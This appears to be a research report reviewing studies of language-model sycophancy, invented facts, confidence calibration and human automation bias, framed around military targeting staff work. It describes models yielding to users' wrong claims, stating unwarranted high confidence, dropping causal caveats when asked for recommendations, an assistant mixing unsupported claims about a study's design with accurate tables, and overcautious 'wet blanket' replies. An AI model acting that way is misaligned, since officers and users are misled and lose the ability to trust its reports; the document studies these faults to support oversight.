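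A false-premise test puts the mistake inside a request about something else. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants could name the right poet when asked directly, but they often repeated the error in their analysis. This design measures whether a model corrects a mistake without being asked. An officer who asks for approach routes to "the command post by the river" makes the same kind of request if the site is not a command post.

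Other tests apply pressure over many turns to measure how long a model keeps a correct answer. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) varies the wording of this pressure from gentle doubt to claims of expert consensus and personal appeals such as "My teachers always said". Of the four designs, this is the most similar to a planning session, in which an officer may raise the same suspicion several times.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

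SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, challenges models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. *FIGS* (2026) describes the benchmark's four levels of rebuttal, which start with plain contradiction and then add a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. *PARROT* (2025) gives SycEval's overall sycophancy rate as about 58%. This rate includes any change between right and wrong answers, and most of the changes were from wrong to right, so it is not an error rate.

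The harmful changes, from right to wrong, are easier to interpret, but their rates also vary widely. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of SycEval on their three open models, the finished models had rates of 43% to 68%. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with medical questions from one of SycEval's sources and found that five larger open models abandoned a correct answer only 7% of the time. Ping and colleagues challenged each answer once, whereas Yang and colleagues used all four levels of rebuttal. Ping and colleagues also gave the model the verified answer in half their trials, but the rate without it was still only 7.8%.

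Sycophancy depended more on the question than on the model. In the pushback trials, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 16 times as high for a question that strongly invited sycophancy as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for an especially sycophantic model as for an average model. The results of a military test built on a dozen sites could therefore depend more on the sites chosen than on the model.

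Small changes in wording can also change which model looks worse. SycEval found more sycophancy when the user's claim came before the model's answer than after it, and Ping and colleagues found the reverse. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) traces most of SycEval's gap to whether the prompt names a particular wrong answer. Ping and colleagues used the same false claim in both positions, which may explain the disagreement.

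### Questions and statements

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how a user's wording affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into statements of the same claim, making 440 prompts. They gave these to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a 15-point scale. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements and other non-questions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on that scale. Sycophancy increased as the user moved from a plain statement to "I believe" and then to "I am convinced".

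Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no user opinion to agree with. The topics had no clear answers, so the experiment measured tone and agreement but not factual error.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as a cat's name. Compared with a neutral question, newer models in five of six families agreed less when the user ended with "right?", and GPT-6.1 Sol was 28 points less likely to agree. But when the user stated a decision before asking about it, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Military assessments often take this second form, a stated judgement followed by a request to check it, as when an officer writes "Assessed as a command post. Do you concur?"

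### Current models and flawed instructions

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested four frontier models of 2026 on multiple-choice questions. When the user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these rates measure how often the models deferred, not how often they were wrong. In its own assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The results could both be correct if the tests measure different behavior, but a buyer who read only Anthropic's assessment would not expect a rate as high as 78%.

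The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that models agree with users in order to please them. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the reply made little difference to how far they moved toward a user's wrong answer. They moved further when the wrong answer came from a source described as credible or from a database lookup. A false entry in a unit's files may therefore mislead a model more than a colonel's opinion does.

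There is less public evidence about the models now in Maven. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found moderate to high sycophancy in the commercial version of Grok 4.20 and the least in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The same study found less sycophancy in conflicts at work than in personal ones. Anthropic's figures on real conversations, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, are consistent with this. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Rates from everyday chat may therefore overstate sycophancy in staff work, which is mostly impersonal.

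The civilian study closest to the case of a commander's mistaken order is probably *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 30 business scenarios and tested how the models responded to flawed directives from a manager. Some models challenged the faulty assumptions and others tended to comply. Advice improved when people first resolved ambiguities in the request, and the largest gain was in keeping to the stated constraints. A military staff could likewise have someone clarify an order before it reaches the model, but this would not correct an order that is clear but mistaken, such as one that names the wrong building.

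### Remedies in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to ask a neutral question. Dubois and colleagues tested an automatic version in which one model rewrote the user's statement as a question and passed only the question to a second model. This reduced sycophancy more than having a single model rewrite the statement and then answer it. Telling the model not to be sycophantic also helped, but less than either of these methods. Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" had only a small effect.

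A formal setting may also help. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that one model agreed with 93% of opinions when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, 5% under a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. A terse military interface might therefore produce less flattery than a consumer chatbot. But in that experiment the model mostly declined to take either side, which would be of little use to an officer who needs an assessment.

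Wording a question neutrally doesn't remove opinions that the system itself adds to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. If a military assistant stores an officer's past assessments and inserts them into new sessions, the prompt may reveal his opinion even when his question is neutral.

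Supplying the correct answer is also only a partial fix. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, putting the verified answer in the model's instructions cut sycophancy from 3.7% to 1.3% when the user's first question contained the false claim, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when the user disputed a correct answer.

The length of the reply also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counted how often models under pushback corrected wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones. It found that even a challenge that gave no reasons could lead a model to usefully correct itself, if the model had room to reason before answering. An interface that allows only a one-word verdict leaves no room for that reasoning.

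### Training against sycophancy, and overcorrection

Developers can also train a model on examples in which it keeps a correct answer under pressure. But the model may then learn to ignore a user who is right. In the worked example, the officer was right in 14 of his 38 disagreements with the independent aid.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between resisting unsupported objections and accepting genuine evidence in four small open models. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported objections, it abandoned correct answers less often on a fact-checking task, by 33 percentage points, but it also corrected wrong answers less often when shown genuine evidence, by about 50 points. Training on both skills together helped, but no model improved at both on all four datasets.

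*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained against sycophancy with an older fine-tuning method accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections. The paper's own method, which trains the model's reasoning, raised acceptance to between 65% and 80% while keeping resistance to false claims high. Training can therefore reduce the trade-off between resisting false claims and accepting valid corrections, at least in small models.

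Frontier models also show signs of overcorrecting for sycophancy. When a source described as reliable suggested an answer, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was less sycophantic but also harder to correct. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 likewise notes a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or dismissive.

Officers can make a model more likely to correct their mistakes by attaching the original report. Ma and colleagues found that all four models they tested corrected fewer mistakes when the same evidence appeared as the user's own claim. For Qwen3 8B, the correction rate fell from 54% to 40%.

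It is uncertain whether any of this training would carry over to military work. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas also improved the models' own conduct in quite different situations. Training directly on cases like those in a test raised the score on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

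Parikh's results look like an example of poor generalisation. The newer models resisted agreeing when users asked "right?" or "correct?", but agreed when users stated the same preference in a plain sentence. If their developers trained them on civilian conversations in which people seek approval, the models may have learned to recognise requests for approval. Orders and terse intelligence summaries do not sound like such requests, so low sycophancy in civilian tests is weak evidence of how the models will respond to them.

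### Military tasks and senior rank

None of these tests used a military task or gave the user a military rank. A less well-known public test may have done so, and armed forces may have run their own tests without publishing the results.

Ping and colleagues varied the user's claimed profession, which is the closest substitute for rank. After answering correctly, models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from supposed physicians and 5.1% of those from laypeople. Adjusted for differences between questions and models, the odds of a model giving in were 2.6 times as high for physicians as for laypeople. This suggests that a claimed title can matter, although the most resistant model gave in to physicians only 0.5% of the time.

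Success rates did not follow the hospital hierarchy. Medical students succeeded 8.2% of the time and nurses 5.8%, although an experienced nurse usually knows more about patient care than a student does. A physician's title is also evidence of medical knowledge, whereas a general's title is evidence of authority but not much evidence that he has looked at the imagery of a particular compound. A test of rank would need to separate authority from knowledge, for instance by comparing a general who has not read the reports with a sergeant who has watched the site for a week.

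## Tests of the models: invented facts and misplaced confidence

A neutral question keeps the officer's opinion out of the prompt, but the model can still cite a radio intercept that never happened. If it presents the invented intercept as confidently as the facts around it, the officer cannot tell which claims to check.

### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has never seen, but it can still produce a date in the right format. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three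 different dates, all wrong.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from plausible false ones. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter by labelling a statement "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the sorter makes many mistakes on an even mix of true and false statements, the model must also write many false ones:

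share of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both are usually small after the first stage of training. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is 1/364. If a fact has no pattern and never appeared in the training text, the error rate for sorting valid answers from wrong ones is one half, and the bound approaches 100%. A related result for rare facts is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

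Call signs, grid references and intercept dates are also arbitrary facts, and most of the ones a headquarters needs were never in any commercial model's training text.

A model could still say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the second stage of training, which turns the imitator into an assistant, discourages this because developers aim for high scores on tests that give no credit for it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess the others correctly one time in four. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance on the other 40, but guessing raises its score to 70 while producing 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

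They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects to score:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A guess has an expected score above zero only when *p* exceeds the threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the guesser in the example falls from 70 points to 40 while the honest model keeps its 60. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. An armed force could write its own tests this way, with a higher threshold for target identification than for travel forms. The incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic, but it is not known how much confabulation would disappear if developers changed the scoring.

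*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Preference training can therefore reward unwarranted certainty as well as agreement.

Some researchers think no remedy can be complete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct answer to every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". Such a program would never state a falsehood, but it would be of little use to a planner. The two positions are probably compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include declining to answer.

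### What access to documents fixes

Most workplace assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a set of files and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The model can then copy a call sign from those passages instead of producing one from memory. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced confabulation, but they add that a model that learned to guess in training may still do so when the search finds nothing useful.

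Retrieval does not help when the record is wrong. Suppose the unit's files contain a 2016 survey that lists the walled compound as an army signals post, and nobody has recorded that a telephone company took it over in 2021. The model will report a signals post and cite the survey. The citation is real and the summary is accurate, so the answer would get full marks on a test that only compares answers with their sources. An outdated record was also behind the strike on the school in Minab.

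Showing each record's date would help, but if a clerk copied the 2016 survey into a new database last month, it may have last month's date. The officer needs to know when someone last observed the site.

A model can also miss a correct record among many others. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Accuracy was between 4 and 18 percentage points lower when the models received the whole set than when they received only the documents that contained the answer. On questions that required five linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. One of Sánchez's examples of such work is finding which version of a fund's rules was in force on the day of a meeting. A targeting staff does something similar when it checks which version of a no-strike list applies today.

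The experiment does not distinguish between failing to find a document and misreading it, and these faults need different fixes. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, also found that his automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true accuracy was probably somewhat higher.

While preparing the paper, Sánchez used Anthropic's Fable 5 as an assistant. It gave him accurate tables from his result files and, in the same tone, three unsupported claims about how he had designed the study. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates a risk of partial checking. An officer who verifies the grid reference and date in a model's answer may assume the explanation is also sound.

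### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model makes 100 judgements at 90% confidence and 70 are right. The calibration gap, which is average stated confidence minus accuracy, is 20 percentage points. The Brier score measures the error on each judgement and averages the squares:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 judgements and 70 are correct, each correct judgement contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the model had stated 70% every time, its score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No other single figure would have scored better, because 70% was the model's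 actual rate of being right.

The calibration gap can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the same model also makes 100 judgements at 60%, of which 80 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are now both 75%, so the gap is zero, although the model was 20 points too confident in one group and 20 points too cautious in the other. Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting judgements into bins by stated confidence, taking the size of the gap in each bin, and averaging the gaps:

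ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*|

In this formula, *n*_b is the number of judgements in bin *b*, and *n* is the total. For the 200 judgements, the expected calibration error is 20 points.

A low expected calibration error does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has an error of zero, but an officer cannot use its figures to decide which assessments to check first. A second model with the same accuracy might state 90% for half its assessments and 50% for the rest, and be right at those rates. Its expected calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.17 instead of 0.21, and an officer with time to check only half the assessments could choose the ones stated at 50%.

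All these measures need many cases with known answers. If a headquarters tests a model on 20 sites and the model's true accuracy is 70%, the measured accuracy will often be off by 10 points or more.

### Three signals of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it computes while writing, the percentage it states when asked, or how often it gives the same answer in repeated runs. These can differ widely for the same answer.

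Token probabilities are the probabilities a model gives to each possible next fragment of text. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probability of "B". Token probabilities are usually well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after the second. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six open models. The second stage raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to the error.

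Token probabilities are also awkward to use in staff work. Many commercial providers do not release them, and a written assessment has no single token that represents its conclusion. The model might divide its probability between "command post" and "headquarters", which would make it look unsure of its conclusion when it was only choosing between words.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a model gives its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is itself generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is not the same as learning how often it is right. Its stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers either as the model's own or as the user's. When the answers were labelled as the model's own, stated percentages averaged 18 points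 higher and ratings in words such as "high" averaged 27 points higher.

A simple remedy, which improved calibration in these tests, is to paste the model's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be correct. An officer should avoid calling the answer his own opinion, since that could invite sycophancy. The size of the effect on current commercial models is uncertain because the six models tested were fairly small, and the researchers made each model treat every option in turn as its own answer, including three wrong ones it might never have chosen.

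Asking a model the same question several times can expose an invented answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, so a user who asked more than once would have had reason to doubt them. But agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is right. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered two or three, although there is only one. Ten runs may well all return "signals post" if the files contain only the outdated survey, and they may all repeat the officer's suspicion if the prompt contains it.

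Comparing different models is a stronger check, but their errors are also linked. Sánchez found that his six models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' failures was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional correction. Agreement between Maven's ChatGPT and Grok is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analysts.

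### Results for recent models

The best-calibrated models of early 2026 did about as well as one human volunteer on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

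Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, scored 0.367, worse than several older models. A contractor that replaces a large model with a faster one from the same company may therefore make calibration much worse.

On the unanswerable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of about 25%, which is a reasonable way to indicate ignorance when the format requires an answer. In free-form work, a model has more opportunities to give an unfounded answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, showing that training a model to reason at length can make it less likely to decline a question that has no answer.

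Sánchez's test is closer to staff work because the models had to search files before answering. He asked for a confidence score with each answer. For answers that two of the models gave with a score of at least 90, the results were:

| Model | Documents supplied | Answers | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Only those needed | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Whole folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
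| Fable 5 | Only those needed | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Whole folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

With only the documents it needed, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of at least 90, so the scores were almost no help in finding the wrong answers. Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was close to calibrated at the top of the scale, but its answers scored in the 80s were right only 65% of the time.

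The flawed grader also made the models look more overconfident by marking correct answers wrong. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence score of 80 or more, compared with about 50% under the corrected grading. Sánchez also reports that no model declined to answer. This is weak evidence about abstention, because the required format had a field for an answer and the scoring gave no credit for leaving it out.

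OpenAI's models can still rank their own chances of success to some extent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model tried the remaining 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen success had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such estimates could help a staff decide what to check first, even if the percentages are too high.

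Newer models may also give answers that better match their stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this in tests where models judged whether a text was faithful to its source.

None of these studies covers the versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for military use. Developers can also correct a model's confidence percentages without changing the model itself, for instance by replacing every "98%" with the accuracy that such answers had in earlier tests, which would be about 82% for GPT-5.6-sol on Sánchez's questions. They would have to redo the correction whenever a contractor changed the model, and it might fail on a different kind of question.

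### "Likely" and "high confidence"

Intelligence reports usually express uncertainty in words, and agencies have long worried that readers will interpret them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled an early Cold War estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. His office had to decide how likely an attack was and then find language to convey exactly that judgement.

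American agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives each term a probability range. The right-hand column of the table shows how people outside the agencies understood the same or similar terms in a survey reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

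| Term in the directive | Prescribed range | Median in the public survey |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 2% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 5% ("highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% ("about even") |
| Likely | 55–80% | 70% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90% ("highly likely") |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95% |

Language models do not always use these words as people do. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to give percentages for 17 such terms and compared its answers with a survey of 123 people. The answers differed significantly on 12 terms. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but its median for "likely" was 15 points away from theirs. If people mean 70%, a 15-point shift in either direction reaches or passes the edge of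 the directive's range. The older GPT-3.5 was closer to people overall. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" also differed by 10 points between Chinese and English, which could matter to allies who share translated reports.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a developer could put the directive's table in a current model's instructions. The table would define the terms, but it would not make the model's judgements calibrated. If GPT-5.6-sol expressed its stated confidence of 98% as "almost certain" on questions like Sánchez's, it would be using the prescribed term for that figure, but its actual accuracy of 82% would call for "very likely". A tester can check calibration by collecting a model's past assessments and seeing whether those it called "likely" were correct between 55% and 80% of the time.

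This scale measures how likely an event is. "High confidence" is separate from it, and in the directive it describes the basis for a judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, so "We assess with high confidence that the compound is likely a command post" would break the rule.

However, the directive does not define "high confidence". A paper from the National Intelligence University says analysts and agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently as a result. In another explanation, reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), the director's office says the term generally indicates high-quality information from multiple sources.

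An interface that displayed a model's "90%" as "high confidence" would therefore mislead a trained reader. Suppose one reliable informant says that the compound is a command post, and the files contain no other relevant evidence. A 90% probability might be fair, but an analyst could reasonably have low confidence in a judgement that rests on one person. The label "high confidence" would wrongly suggest that several good sources supported it. Experiments on people would be needed to measure how much weight officers give to such a label.

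### Easy tasks, repeated

A headquarters that puts the same kind of question to a model every hour needs it to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. Each of the five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not apply it reliably.

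Even a small error rate adds up over a day's work. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 20 look-ups all right only 54% of the time. Because models can be inconsistent, a single successful demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. A commander who watches a model correctly count the vehicles in one photograph has learned little about whether it will count correctly in the next.

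Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and that giving models more time to reason helped far less with these than with text. This is a reason to be cautious about using a general language model to read drone imagery, although Maven has specialised software for that. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions, so the scores do not give an error rate for easy tasks in general.

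### Military scenarios and requests for advice

Public studies of language models in military scenarios have mostly examined what the models choose to do. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that older models gave inconsistent free-text answers in a simulated crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played the countries involved. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini chose 0.90, so switching models could change the advice a staff receives even with the same scenario and instructions.

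The models' choices also changed as a simulation went on. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of harm, but the crises were also developing, which could explain the rise.

The simulations cannot show whether a model is overconfident. Drinkall's four measures do not cover a model's stated confidence or the quality of its reasons, and Drinkall notes that strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer to score against. A calibration test would need questions with a single right answer, such as the function of a site that troops later entered. Sánchez plans to adapt his document test to defence staff work, which would come closer to such a test.

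A civilian experiment suggests that asking a model for advice can by itself make it omit warnings. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. Okumura presented each scenario to four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, either as an academic question or as a request for practical help. The models warned that the evidence did not establish causation in 92% to 100% of academic cases but in only 7% to 18% of practical ones. When the practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or an explanation to support one, 1 of 200 replies included the warning.

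The same thing could happen in a headquarters. Suppose enemy rocket fire halves in the week after strikes on three suspected command posts. If an officer asks whether the strikes caused the drop, a model might mention that the enemy could be short of rockets or moving its launchers. But if the officer asks what to strike next and how to justify it to the general, the model might treat the strikes' success as established, even if the officer has expressed no view about the cause.

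The models could evidently give the warning, since it appeared in 71% to 100% of cases when Okumura followed the practical answers with a one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement in terms of causal relationships. A staff could add that request to its standard prompts with almost no effort. But in all six scenarios the correct response was to withhold a causal claim, so the experiment does not show whether the request would also make a model warn against causal claims that the evidence supports. A military version of the experiment would need some cases in which the strikes did reduce the rocket fire.

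## Experiments on automation bias in military tasks

An overconfident answer does harm only when somebody acts on it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people act on wrong advice from machines, mostly in aviation and medicine, and a few recent experiments have used military tasks. The aids in these experiments were monitors, alarms and classifiers that did not converse with users or take their opinions as input, so the results concern automation bias and provide little evidence about sycophancy.

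### Flight simulators

The standard experiment on omission and commission errors used 80 student volunteers and a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Half of the students flew with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, found that the students without the computer performed better. The aided students had a much lower response rate, even though they had the same instruments and therefore the information they needed to catch the computer's failures.

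Experienced pilots made such errors too, though students might be unusually easy to mislead. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that offered chances for both kinds of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they also tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. In a military investigation, an officer who approved a strike on the telephone exchange might likewise sincerely recall checking the imagery and seeing military vehicles there.

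Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, applied the argument to military command. Cummings argued that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, that time pressure can make this worse, and that operators in time-critical command should therefore stay actively involved in the decision. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on an AI system when working against a timer, which is consistent with Cummings's point about time pressure.

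A better aid can make its users less careful. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that occasional failures remind users to check the aid. The finding fits the earlier invented example of reviewers who checked a better model less carefully, but it does not show that a better aid leaves more errors overall.

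An experiment with mammograms shows how quickly people can come to trust a system too much after it performs well. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

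### Nine thousand civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question with a military task and a much larger sample. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback.

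Participants then completed ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture and some features partly or wholly hidden. After giving an answer, they usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could then change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as "still undergoing testing". They also randomized whether the advice was right.

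Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they switched when the adviser disagreed with them. On a question with two possible answers, advice that is right half the time will contradict the first answer in about half of all rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If almost nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, participants switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

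The best-known result concerns people's background in AI, measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience with it. With an AI adviser, people with the least background had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. In this comparison, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed know when to question it.

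The curve is weaker evidence for this account than it looks, because it plots all switches, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. A person who switches 25% of the time is not necessarily more biased than one who switches 16% of the time. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

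Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results fits the account better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so those with more background may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they put into the task.

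Skill at the task itself also made people harder to sway. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time with an AI adviser, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### West Point cadets and matched civilians

The West Point study that Horowitz and Kahn ran with Laura Resnick Samotin found a large difference between military personnel and civilians. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that civilians were suitable participants because there was no reason to think military personnel would do this task differently.

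In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, emailed 529 cadets and offered a little course credit for taking part. The same ten identifications were completed by 236 of them. Kahn and colleagues compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

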